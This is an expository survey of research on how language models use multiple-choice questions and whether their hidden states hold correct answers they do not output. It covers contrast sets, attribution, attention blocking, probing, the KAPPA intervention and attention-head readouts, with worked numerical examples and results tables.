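In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out that removing part of a prompt may change a model's behavior simply because the resulting prompt is unusual. Instead of removing the part, they replace it with the corresponding part of another example chosen at random and count how often the prediction changes. In their tests on GPT-3, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy but made it less sensitive to the replacement.

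Their tasks had a fallback label, such as "neutral" or "no answer", for texts that do not belong together. An ordinary multiple-choice question has no such label, so a model that reads a question about planets above a list of gases still has to pick a gas. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the question. Editing the question so that another option becomes right avoids this problem.

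### Contrast sets

A contrast set applies such an edit across a whole test. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built one by searching 7,611 existing commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer meant the same as one of the other's wrong options. For example, if one question has the right answer "the sun" and the wrong option "rain", and another has the reverse, both can use the options "the sun" and "rain". The search gave 410 pairs, or 820 questions.

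A model that ignores the question and picks the same option for both questions in a pair gets exactly one right, so it scores 50%. A model that scores 80% must have answered both questions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, which it can do only by changing its choice when the question changes.

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma. They compared each model's rank on the original questions with its rank on the contrast set, where they expected a model that relied heavily on the options to rank lower. The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. If there were no ties, only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and three with ten.

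The unchanged ranking is good evidence that no model got its rank from the options alone. It is weaker evidence about how much the models used the questions, because the ranking would also stay the same if they all relied on the options equally. Accuracy relative to 50% measures their use of the questions more directly.

Balepur and Rudinger also warn against Raman and colleagues' method of subtracting the options-only score from the full score. The subtraction counts every item that a model can answer from the options alone as one where it doesn't use the question, so it can understate how much the model uses questions.

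*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups. The model has to match several questions to their answers in one shared list of candidates, and it cannot tell from the list alone which answer belongs to which question. The main difficulty is that an answer to one question may also fit another. On QuALITY, a reading test, a check flagged 113 of 1,500 questions for problems of this kind, and 72.3% of the groups had no flagged question.

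Models also change their answers after edits that should not matter. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to medical exam cases. In one case where "teardrop cells" was a wrong option, the sentence said that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Nine open-weight models lost between 19 and 32 points. The researchers chose the most misleading sentence they could find for each case, so ordinary irrelevant text would lower scores less. Still, the result shows that an answer can depend on the question's text for the wrong reason, such as an irrelevant word that also appears in an option.

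### What the written reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning may show directly whether it used the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the question. Each model answered items from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, both directly and after reasoning step by step.

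Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was in the prompt (the paper's introduction says 27), but in only 15 when it was not. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores for all three models, so they made more use of the question when they could reason before answering.

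The researchers then sorted 180 options-only reasoning texts on ARC by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. *BenchMarker* distinguishes such correct guesses from shortcuts by having a second model judge whether the guessed question means the same as the real one.

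Shallow cues also worked badly on ARC, where their presence roughly halved the odds that the model was right. No strategy had a significant effect on MMLU.

The researchers gave the models the same ARC and MMLU items with the questions included and examined their reasoning again. The models still mentioned shallow cues, but usually as a check after solving the problem. On a question about a turtle, for example, one model noted that some of the speeds were implausibly fast. If the written reasoning is accurate, the models mostly answered the question before turning to these cues.

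Two checks tested whether the reasoning texts are accurate. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the text more than 90% of the time, so the two are consistent. When the researchers altered the options in 42 items, for example by adding a duplicate of the right answer, three models always either mentioned the alteration or changed their answer. Neither check shows that the text describes what caused the choice, and the paper treats the texts only as "soft evidence". Hong and colleagues give an example of reasoning that doesn't match the answer. Llama 3.1 8B called a parrot in the question a red herring, then used it as a clue and answered "teardrop cells". When Hong and colleagues blocked the model's access to that sentence, it gave the right answer.

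### Attribution to the question's words

Attribution methods score each token of the prompt by its effect on the answer. The simplest method removes one token and runs the model again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score as the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability with the token divided by its probability without it. If removing "atmosphere" lowers the probability of B from 80% to 20%, the score is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39. Removing tokens one at a time can miss the effect of information that appears twice, because the model can still use the remaining copy.

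Gradient-based methods need only one forward and one backward pass. *ABLE* (2026) applies one of them, gradient × input, to multiple-choice questions. For question token *t* and option *c*:

score = *e*_t · (gradient of *S*_c with respect to *e*_t)

Here *e*_t is the token's embedding and *S*_c is the log-probability of the option's text. The score estimates how much *S*_c would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that *S*_c falls in proportion to the shrinkage, which is often untrue in large networks. *ABLE* uses these scores to compare models, not to test whether their answers depend on the question.

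Integrated gradients drops that assumption by adding up gradients along a path from an empty question to the full one. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used it on earlier systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages. Words such as "a" and "the" sometimes scored high while more meaningful words scored low, and the researchers used this to write altered questions that the systems got wrong. But in language models, the points along the path are unlike any real text, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that this distorts the results.

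Attribution can mislead by giving a large share to text that adds almost nothing to accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. In the second order, removing the passage hardly changed accuracy, yet gradient × input still assigned it 34% of the total attribution, compared with 80% in the first order. The passage may have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong, but even then, the attribution would not show that the models had understood it.

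### Blocking attention to the question

Attention blocking stops later positions from attending to the question. At chosen positions and layers, researchers set the attention scores for the question's tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the answer changes, the model needed information that passed through the blocked connections.

The result depends on which connections an experiment cuts. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images, stops only the answer position from attending to the question. The tokens in between can still attend to the question and pass its content to the answer position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, with an experiment in which the answer letter depended on one token that named a shape.

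| Positions that could not attend to the shape token | Letter unchanged |
|---|---|
| Only the final position | 99.7% |
| Only the tokens in between | 90.6% |
| All later positions | 25.3% |

Either of the first two tests alone would suggest that the shape token hardly mattered.

The same caution applies to *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), which studied a small model that scores each option at a special marker token. Blocking the markers' attention to the question in the tested layers had no effect. Other tokens could have passed the question's content to the markers, or the model may not have needed that content, since options such as "billing" and "technical" already make the task fairly clear.

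Hong and colleagues applied a more complete block to four-option medical questions. They blocked every later position's access to one sentence of the case at a time, in every layer, and measured how much this reduced the top letter's logit lead over the second letter. If B leads D by 3.0 in the original run and by 0.5 with a sentence blocked, that sentence scores 2.5. They then blocked the highest-scoring sentence in cases with no misleading sentence added. Accuracy fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points in three models with about 8 billion parameters, for example from 61.7% to 52.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these models' correct answers therefore depended on a single sentence of the case. Because the rest of the case stayed in place, the test doesn't measure how much the answers depend on the whole question.

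Blocking a sentence completely worked much like deleting it. The two gave the same accuracy in the researchers' main method, and blocking a known misleading sentence restored accuracy to near its original level. A partial block can lower accuracy more than deletion does. When Ok and Lee stopped only the options from attending to the passage, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, well below the roughly 54% that the models scored with no passage. Missing information cannot explain the extra drop of about 12 points, so the block probably also created a combination of hidden states that never occurs in normal use.

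The amount of attention the question receives is a poor guide to its influence on the answer, though it is easier to measure. Khan and colleagues found that layers with more attention to the names of the options also tended to have a larger effect on the answer (a rank correlation of 0.73), but for individual heads the correlation was 0.01. Hong and colleagues found that average attention was worse than blocking at picking out the misleading sentence. When they moved that sentence earlier in the case, accuracy changed by up to 13.4 points using attention and by at most 3.2 using blocking.

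Blocking can also show at which layers the question's content reaches the options. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) used blocking on LLaVA-v1.5-13b with image questions that named two possible answers. Information from the rest of the question reached both the true and the false option in lower layers, then moved from the options to the last position in higher layers. This would explain why blocking only the last position's access to the question has so little effect.

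### Copying hidden states from another question

Activation patching can replace the question inside the network while leaving the text of the prompt unchanged. Researchers would run the model on the photosynthesis question, with the same four gases in the same order, and copy the hidden states at that question's tokens into a run on the atmosphere question. They would then check whether the answer changes from nitrogen to carbon dioxide.

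Patching the question's hidden states at the bottom of the network is the same as editing the question. Patching them in higher layers shows whether later computation still uses those positions. If the answer stays at nitrogen, the options' hidden states may already contain information from the original question, so patching too late can make the answer seem not to depend on the question when it does.

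No published study appears to have run this test on text questions with lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues and Wong and colleagues changed the options or their labels but not the question, so their results concern the choice of letter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest. It patches between "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same list of countries, but the options have no letters. It uses the patches as training data for models that describe their own workings.

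## Do hidden states hold correct answers that the model does not give?

A small classifier can sometimes decode the right option from a model's hidden states when the model outputs a wrong one. The classifier is hardly more accurate than the model on most school and university subjects, but it can be 20 to 29 percentage points more accurate on questions that invite a popular misconception or a stereotype.

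Wong and colleagues found that probes could pick out the correct answer soon after the model had read the options, but they did not report separately on the questions the models got wrong. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compares the answer a probe decodes with the answer the model gives, and calls the difference the knowledge-prediction gap.

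### Two probes on the same hidden state

Their main experiments used the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 11 tests with three or four options. The prompt ended with words such as "The correct answer is (", so that the option label came next. At every layer, the researchers saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained two linear probes on it. They trained the knowledge probe to predict the correct option, taken from the answer key, and the prediction probe to predict the option the model chose. If the model answers "oxygen" to the atmosphere question, the knowledge probe is trained to predict "nitrogen" and the prediction probe is trained to predict "oxygen".

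A strong letter bias would also pull the model's choices away from the right answers. To limit this, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats on a validation set and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly over the options. They also asked each question with its options in several orders. They then picked the layer with the most accurate knowledge probe from those where the prediction probe matched the model's choice on more than 85% of validation questions.

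They measured the gap in three ways:

accuracy gain = accuracy of the knowledge probe − accuracy of the model

agreement = share of questions on which the probe and the model choose the same option

KL divergence = sum over the options of *p*_M × ln(*p*_M / *p*_K)

Here *p*_M is the model's probability for an option and *p*_K is the knowledge probe's. A larger accuracy gain means a larger gap, although three table captions in the paper mistakenly reverse this relationship.

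| Test | Qwen accuracy | Gain | Agreement | Llama accuracy | Gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (logic) | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| BBH-NLP (language) | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
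| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ-Religion (stereotypes) | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |

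The probe's gains are close to zero on four of the five knowledge tests and modest on the reasoning tests. On MMLU STEM, Llama gets 45% of the questions wrong, and the probe recovers the correct answer to almost none of them. Most of these errors therefore look like missing knowledge, or at least knowledge that a linear probe at this position cannot find.

The large gains on BBQ come from questions whose right answer is that the text does not settle the matter, which make up about half of the benchmark. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models are too quick to give a definite answer. A probe trained on the answer key could correct this tendency without any more information about individual questions, so a gain alone does not show that the model's hidden states held the correct answers.

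### What agreement and divergence add

Low agreement does not always mean that the hidden state holds a better answer. On TruthfulQA, Qwen and its probe disagree on 38.2% of the questions, and the probe is 21.3 points more accurate. The probe alone is therefore right on between 21% and 30% of all questions, and the model alone is right on at most 8.5%. On GSM8k, Llama and its probe disagree on 46.3% of the questions, but the probe is only 4.1 points more accurate. In most of these disagreements, either both are wrong or the probe's correct answers are offset by questions that only the model gets right.

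KL divergence is harder to interpret, because it also rises when the model is more confident than the probe. If a model gives nitrogen almost 100% and the probe gives it 58%, they agree on the answer, but the divergence is about 0.54. This probably explains why Qwen's divergence is similar on MMLU Social Sciences (0.72) and BBH-Algorithmic (0.70), even though agreement is 95.9% on the first and 69.6% on the second.

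A probe can also greatly underestimate what the model can work out. On GSM8k, Qwen scored 47.8% in multiple choice and its knowledge probe scored 50.3%, but the model scored 91.6% when it answered freely. This is probably because free answers let the model write out calculations, while the probe reads only the hidden state just before the label. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained to write out intermediate steps make poor use of their hidden states when they have to answer immediately.

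### Larger models

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of other sizes and families.

| Model | TruthfulQA, model | TruthfulQA, probe | GSM8k, model | GSM8k, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7 | 69.5 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 76.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 80.1 | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 78.7 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 85.8 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
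| Qwen3 32B | 79.5 | 89.1 | – | – |

On TruthfulQA, the probe's lead shrinks from 22.2 points in Qwen3 4B to 14.2 in the 14B model and 9.6 in the 32B model, but the larger models also make fewer errors for a probe to correct. As a share of each model's errors, the lead is 51%, 50% and 47%, respectively. It is between 45% and 52% in all six models, so there is little sign that larger models of this kind make better use of what the probe decodes.

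On GSM8k, the pattern reverses, and the probe scores slightly below Qwen3 4B and 6.9 points below Qwen3 14B. The 14B model's output must depend on information that the probe missed.

Park and colleagues speculate that small models trained to imitate larger ones may absorb knowledge that they cannot use reliably. In Qwen3, the probe's accuracy rises by only about 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the model's own accuracy rises by 23. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found large gaps between probe and model accuracy in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as trained without imitation.

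### The angle between the two signals

Each probe has one direction in the hidden state for every option, and its score for an option depends on how far the state extends along that direction. The scores act as the state's coordinates in the small subspace that these directions span. With four options, at most three dimensions of this subspace affect which option scores highest, because adding the same amount to every score does not change their order.

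To compare the subspaces of the two probes, Park and colleagues measured the principal angles between them. They find the two directions, one from each subspace, that are closest to parallel, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. If *Q*_K and *Q*_P are matrices whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning each subspace, the angles satisfy:

cos θ_*i* = *i*-th singular value of *Q*_Kᵀ *Q*_P

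An average angle of 0° means the subspaces are identical, and 90° means every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. On the three tests with the lowest agreement, the average rose from 60–80° in the middle layers to almost 90° in the late ones. Random subspaces average about 88.7°.

The knowledge and prediction scores for an option can rise and fall together across questions even if their directions are perpendicular. Height and weight, for example, are plotted on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Slides by Park and colleagues give correlations between the two scores of about 0.61 to 0.68 on tests with large gaps and 0.97 to 0.99 on tests with small ones.

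Across eight tests, agreement tended to be lower when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the latter was not statistically significant. The method itself produces some of this relationship, because when a model is nearly always right, both probes train on nearly the same labels and will find similar directions. MMLU STEM is more informative, because Qwen gets 35% of its questions wrong and the two scores are still almost the same. On that test, training on the answer key found hardly anything beyond the model's own choice.

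The slides call the separation a "structural driver" of the gap. Intervening on the hidden state can test this causal claim, which a correlation cannot establish.

### KAPPA: moving the prediction to match the probe

Park and colleagues' intervention, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's. It uses the smallest change that achieves this. Any movement outside the prediction subspace would make the change larger without affecting the prediction scores, so the change must be a combination of the prediction directions. Solving for that combination gives:

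*h*′ = *h* + *W*_pred (*W*_predᵀ *W*_pred)⁻¹ (*s*_know − *s*_pred)

The columns of *W*_pred are the prediction directions, and *s*_know and *s*_pred are the two probes' scores for the original state *h*.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, *h* = (3, 1, 2), and a question has two options, oxygen and nitrogen. The prediction directions are (1, 0, 0) for oxygen and (0, 2, 0) for nitrogen. The knowledge directions are (0, 1, 0) for oxygen and (0, 0, 2) for nitrogen.

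1. The prediction scores are 3 for oxygen and 2 for nitrogen, so the model is heading for "oxygen".
2. The knowledge scores are 1 and 4, which favour nitrogen.
3. Oxygen's prediction score has to fall by 2, and nitrogen's has to rise by 2.
4. KAPPA subtracts 2 from the first number of *h* and adds 1 to the second, which nitrogen's direction doubles.
5. The new state is (1, 2, 2). Its prediction scores are 1 and 4, and the third number has not changed.

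In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by a factor α before matching them, using α = 30 when they changed one layer and α = 10 when they changed three or six. With α = 30, the targets in the example become 30 and 120, and the new state is (30, 60, 2). The reported gains therefore come from matching amplified scores, and matching the original scores might achieve less.

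The table shows accuracy on the six tests with substantial gaps, with KAPPA applied to six layers.

| Test | Qwen | With KAPPA | Probe | Llama | With KAPPA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| BBH-NLP | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
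| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ-Religion | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

On TruthfulQA, Llama recovers 16.8 of the 19.6 points between its own accuracy and the probe's, but Qwen recovers only 5.3 of 21.3. Using more layers does not always help, as Llama did better on BBQ-Religion with three layers (76.5%) than with six. For comparison, contrastive activation addition, an older technique that adds one fixed vector to every hidden state, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 62.3%.

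At the layers KAPPA changes, the prediction subspace is at an average angle of 65° to 70° from the labels' rows in the unembedding matrix. Later layers therefore still have to turn the change into a letter, so KAPPA does not simply raise the logit of the chosen label.

These results show that the hidden state influences the answer along the prediction directions, but not that the answer KAPPA promotes is correct. In Qwen3 14B on GSM8k, where the probe is less accurate than the model, changing one layer raised agreement from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%. On knowledge tests, KAPPA mostly made little difference, although applying it to six layers cut Llama's score on MMLU Social Sciences from 74.0% to 70.5%.

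### Other tests and free answers

Most knowledge probes trained on one test worked poorly on others, which suggests that they had not found a general sign of correctness. The successes were between tests of similar skills. In Llama, probes trained on BBH-NLP raised agreement on GSM8k by 4.8 points, and probes trained on TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points. The second result did not depend on shared labels, because the TruthfulQA prompts had four numbered options and the BBQ prompts had three lettered ones.

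Probes trained on GSM8k and BBH-Algorithmic also helped more on parts of BBH-NLP that require logic, such as working out dates, than on recommending films. Probes trained on GSM8k and BBH-NLP corrected few answers on BBH-Algorithmic and made many correct ones wrong, especially in questions about sequences of events.

Park and colleagues then applied KAPPA to free-form answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, using probes trained on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7% to 89.9% on BBQ-Age, but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k. The paper gives no margins of error. The TruthfulQA result is also hard to explain, because the probes score options 1 to 4 and a free-form prompt has no such options. Some other property of the probes' directions, such as a link with cautious answers, might be responsible.

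### An earlier method: reading the answer from one head

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for unspoken answers without training a probe. They read the answer from the match between an attention head's query and its keys. For each option, their query-key score, or QK-score, is a single dot product:

QK-score of option *i* = *q*_last · *k*_*i*

Here *q*_last is the head's query at the last token of the prompt, and *k*_*i* is its key at the line break after option *i*. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. If the scores for the four gases are 1.2, 3.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer is nitrogen.

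The researchers compute the score before the model applies its rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys so that their match also depends on the distance between them. Leaving out this rotation removes a possible advantage for options at certain distances, but it also means the highest-scoring option may not receive most of the head's attention.

The researchers took 10,000 questions from each of four tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and HaluDialogue (choosing a reply in a conversation). They used the answer key to measure each attention head's accuracy on 5% of the questions, then tested the most accurate head on the rest. Every prompt also included the options "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct.

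The table shows how many points the chosen head gained over the model's own answer, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.7 | +15.7 | +27.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.8 | +5.6 | −0.4 | +23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.4 | +3.5 | +24.8 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.0 | +2.4 | +15.7 | +49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +2.5 | +3.2 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
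| Llama 3 70B Instruct | −0.3 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | +5.6 | +11.3 | +12.0 | +15.9 |

The largest gains come from base models that did very badly on their own. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 18.9% on HaluDialogue, worse than guessing among the four real options, probably because it very often chose one of the two extra options. On MMLU, where the base models did reasonably well, no head scored more than 3.4 points above a base model.

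Tulchinskii and colleagues call the best heads select-and-copy heads, because they pick out an option and copy information from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads 26 and 29 of layer 17, head 19 of layer 16 and head 9 of layer 18 beat the model's own answers on all four tests. Unlike Chinchilla's correct letter heads, they attend to the end of an option's text, as do the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in 2026. The two studies may also overlap in which heads they found, since Sun and colleagues' decision head in Llama 3 8B is head 24 of layer 17, and the head with the same number in Llama 3.1 8B ranks in the top 1% on all four tests.

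Setting the outputs of the select-and-copy heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero lowered accuracy almost to chance, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it less. In the instruction-trained version and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, removing random heads sometimes lowered accuracy about as much as removing the select-and-copy heads.

### How much of the head's advantage remains?

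Several other methods improve a model's answers enough to remove much of the head's advantage. PriDe, a correction for letter bias by Zheng and colleagues, did about as well as the best head in Llama 3.1 8B, and it does not use the answer key.

| Test | Model's answer | With PriDe | Best head | Model's answer after five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
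| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.3 |

A steady preference for certain labels could therefore have hidden the model's choice, so the 25 points that the head gained on HellaSwag need not come from knowledge that later layers lost. But PriDe is not reliable in every model. In Llama 2 7B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the best head reached 33.6%.

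Putting five worked examples in the prompt improved the model's answers at least as much as reading answers from its best attention head without examples. When both used the same five examples, the best head was clearly more accurate than the model's own answers only on HaluDialogue, at 67.0% compared with 61.3%.

Scoring the text of the options also recovers correct answers that the model misses when it answers with a label. In a test on four-option questions without worked examples, text scoring beat the QK-score on all four datasets, by 14 points on HellaSwag and by 2 to 3 points on the other three.

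Using the answer key to choose a head may also inflate that head's score, although picking one head from about a thousand allows far less fitting than training a probe with thousands of weights. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried selecting heads without answers from the real tests. They took the 5% of heads that were best at finding a given word among the options and averaged their scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method beat the model's own answers by 2.7 points on MMLU, 2.5 on CosmosQA and 10.3 on HellaSwag, but only 0.1 on HaluDialogue. These gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that the heads carry information the model fails to use.

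They also ranked heads without an answer key, favouring those that put much of their attention on the options and did not always pick the same option. The top-ranked head was consistently accurate in all three models they examined this way, but some other highly ranked heads did poorly.

After fine-tuning on each test, Llama 2 7B answered more accurately than its best attention head on three of the four tests. On HaluDialogue, the model's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 92.3% and the best head's from 37.1% to 90.5%. Most of the model's gain could not be read from any single head before fine-tuning.

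A later revision of *Listening to the Wise Few* counts how often the head and the model were right on the same questions. It uses the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

| Test | Both right | Only the head right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| HellaSwag | 76.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% |
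| HaluDialogue | 48.1% | 15.1% | 6.4% | 30.4% |

On CosmosQA, the head was right on almost half of the questions that the model got wrong. On MMLU, it was right on about a quarter of them, but it was also wrong on nearly as many questions that the model got right. Always using the head's answer would raise the MMLU score by only about 2 points.

The researchers counted which option each head favoured at every layer of this model. On questions the model got right, up to 22 of the 28 heads in a late layer favoured the correct option. On questions it got wrong, no more than about half the heads in the last third of the network favoured the same option. They concluded that errors mostly reflect a failure to settle on an answer, but that in some cases later layers overwrite a correct answer from the middle of the network, as they had suggested earlier.

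### When the right answer is a runner-up

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that the correct answer is often among the most probable candidates in a model's output even when the model gives a wrong or "unsure" answer. In such cases, researchers can see from the output probabilities, without examining hidden states, that the model favoured the right answer to some extent.

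In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested whether hidden states add anything to this. Rana asked four models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, 2,256 factual questions without answer options, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. In late layers, the hidden state for a new question was closest to the average for the model's own answer 86% to 92% of the time in three models and 94% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden state therefore mostly matched the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

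Rana then looked at near misses, which are questions that a model answered wrongly without options but correctly in at least three of four option orders. In the three larger models, these made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, Rana ranked the right answer among all the candidates in two ways, by how close its average was to the hidden state and by its probability in the output. The measure below shows how well each ranking separates near misses from questions the model also got wrong with options. It is the chance that the right answer ranks higher for a random near miss than for a random question of the other kind, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

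| Model | Rank by hidden state | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The hidden state did better than the output only in the smallest model. Rana took the hidden state from the layer where the answer first becomes easy to read, so the information was available early, but the output contained about as much of it.

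Rana could also correct errors by moving a hidden state from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Late in the network, this corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, compared with 2% to 4% for random moves of the same size. But the method requires knowing the right answer first, and moving the state towards an unrelated wrong answer made the model give that answer almost as reliably. The results therefore show that this part of the hidden state controls the answer, but not whether it already held the right one.

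A probe's lead over the model's output can also depend on how the evaluator reads that output. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B on a task where guessing scores 33.3%. Text scoring did no better than guessing, while a probe at the position of the answer reached 97.2%, or 83.0% when the test used new vocabulary. The paper describes the answer as present in the hidden state but badly aligned with the unembedding matrix. But reading the logits of the labels at the same position was 23.7 points more accurate than text scoring, which accounts for about half of the probe's 48.8-point lead over text scoring.

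## Does a probe find the model's knowledge or learn the task itself?

A probe that beats the model may have found knowledge the model failed to use, or it may have learned something about the test from the answer key. Researchers train the probe on correct answers but don't give them to the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Park and colleagues' knowledge probe has about 16,000 weights, which they fitted to 2,208 TruthfulQA prompts with known answers. The probe's lead of almost 20 points is therefore over a model that was not trained for this test.

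Testing the probe on new questions prevents it from succeeding by memorizing individual answers, but it can still succeed by learning a general pattern. For example, if the right option usually starts with "No", the hidden state may encode which option starts that way, and the probe can learn to pick it. The probe would then do well on new questions whether or not the model knew the answers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

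*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, from a word's hidden state in ELMo, an older language model.

The control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. Nothing in ELMo's training matches these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

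selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe tag words equally well, but the network can learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Linear probes, like those of Park and colleagues, are less able to learn random tags, although the 71.2% accuracy of the linear probe tested here still reflects a lot of memorising.

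Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe, as Park and colleagues did, may therefore favour a layer where labels are easy to learn.

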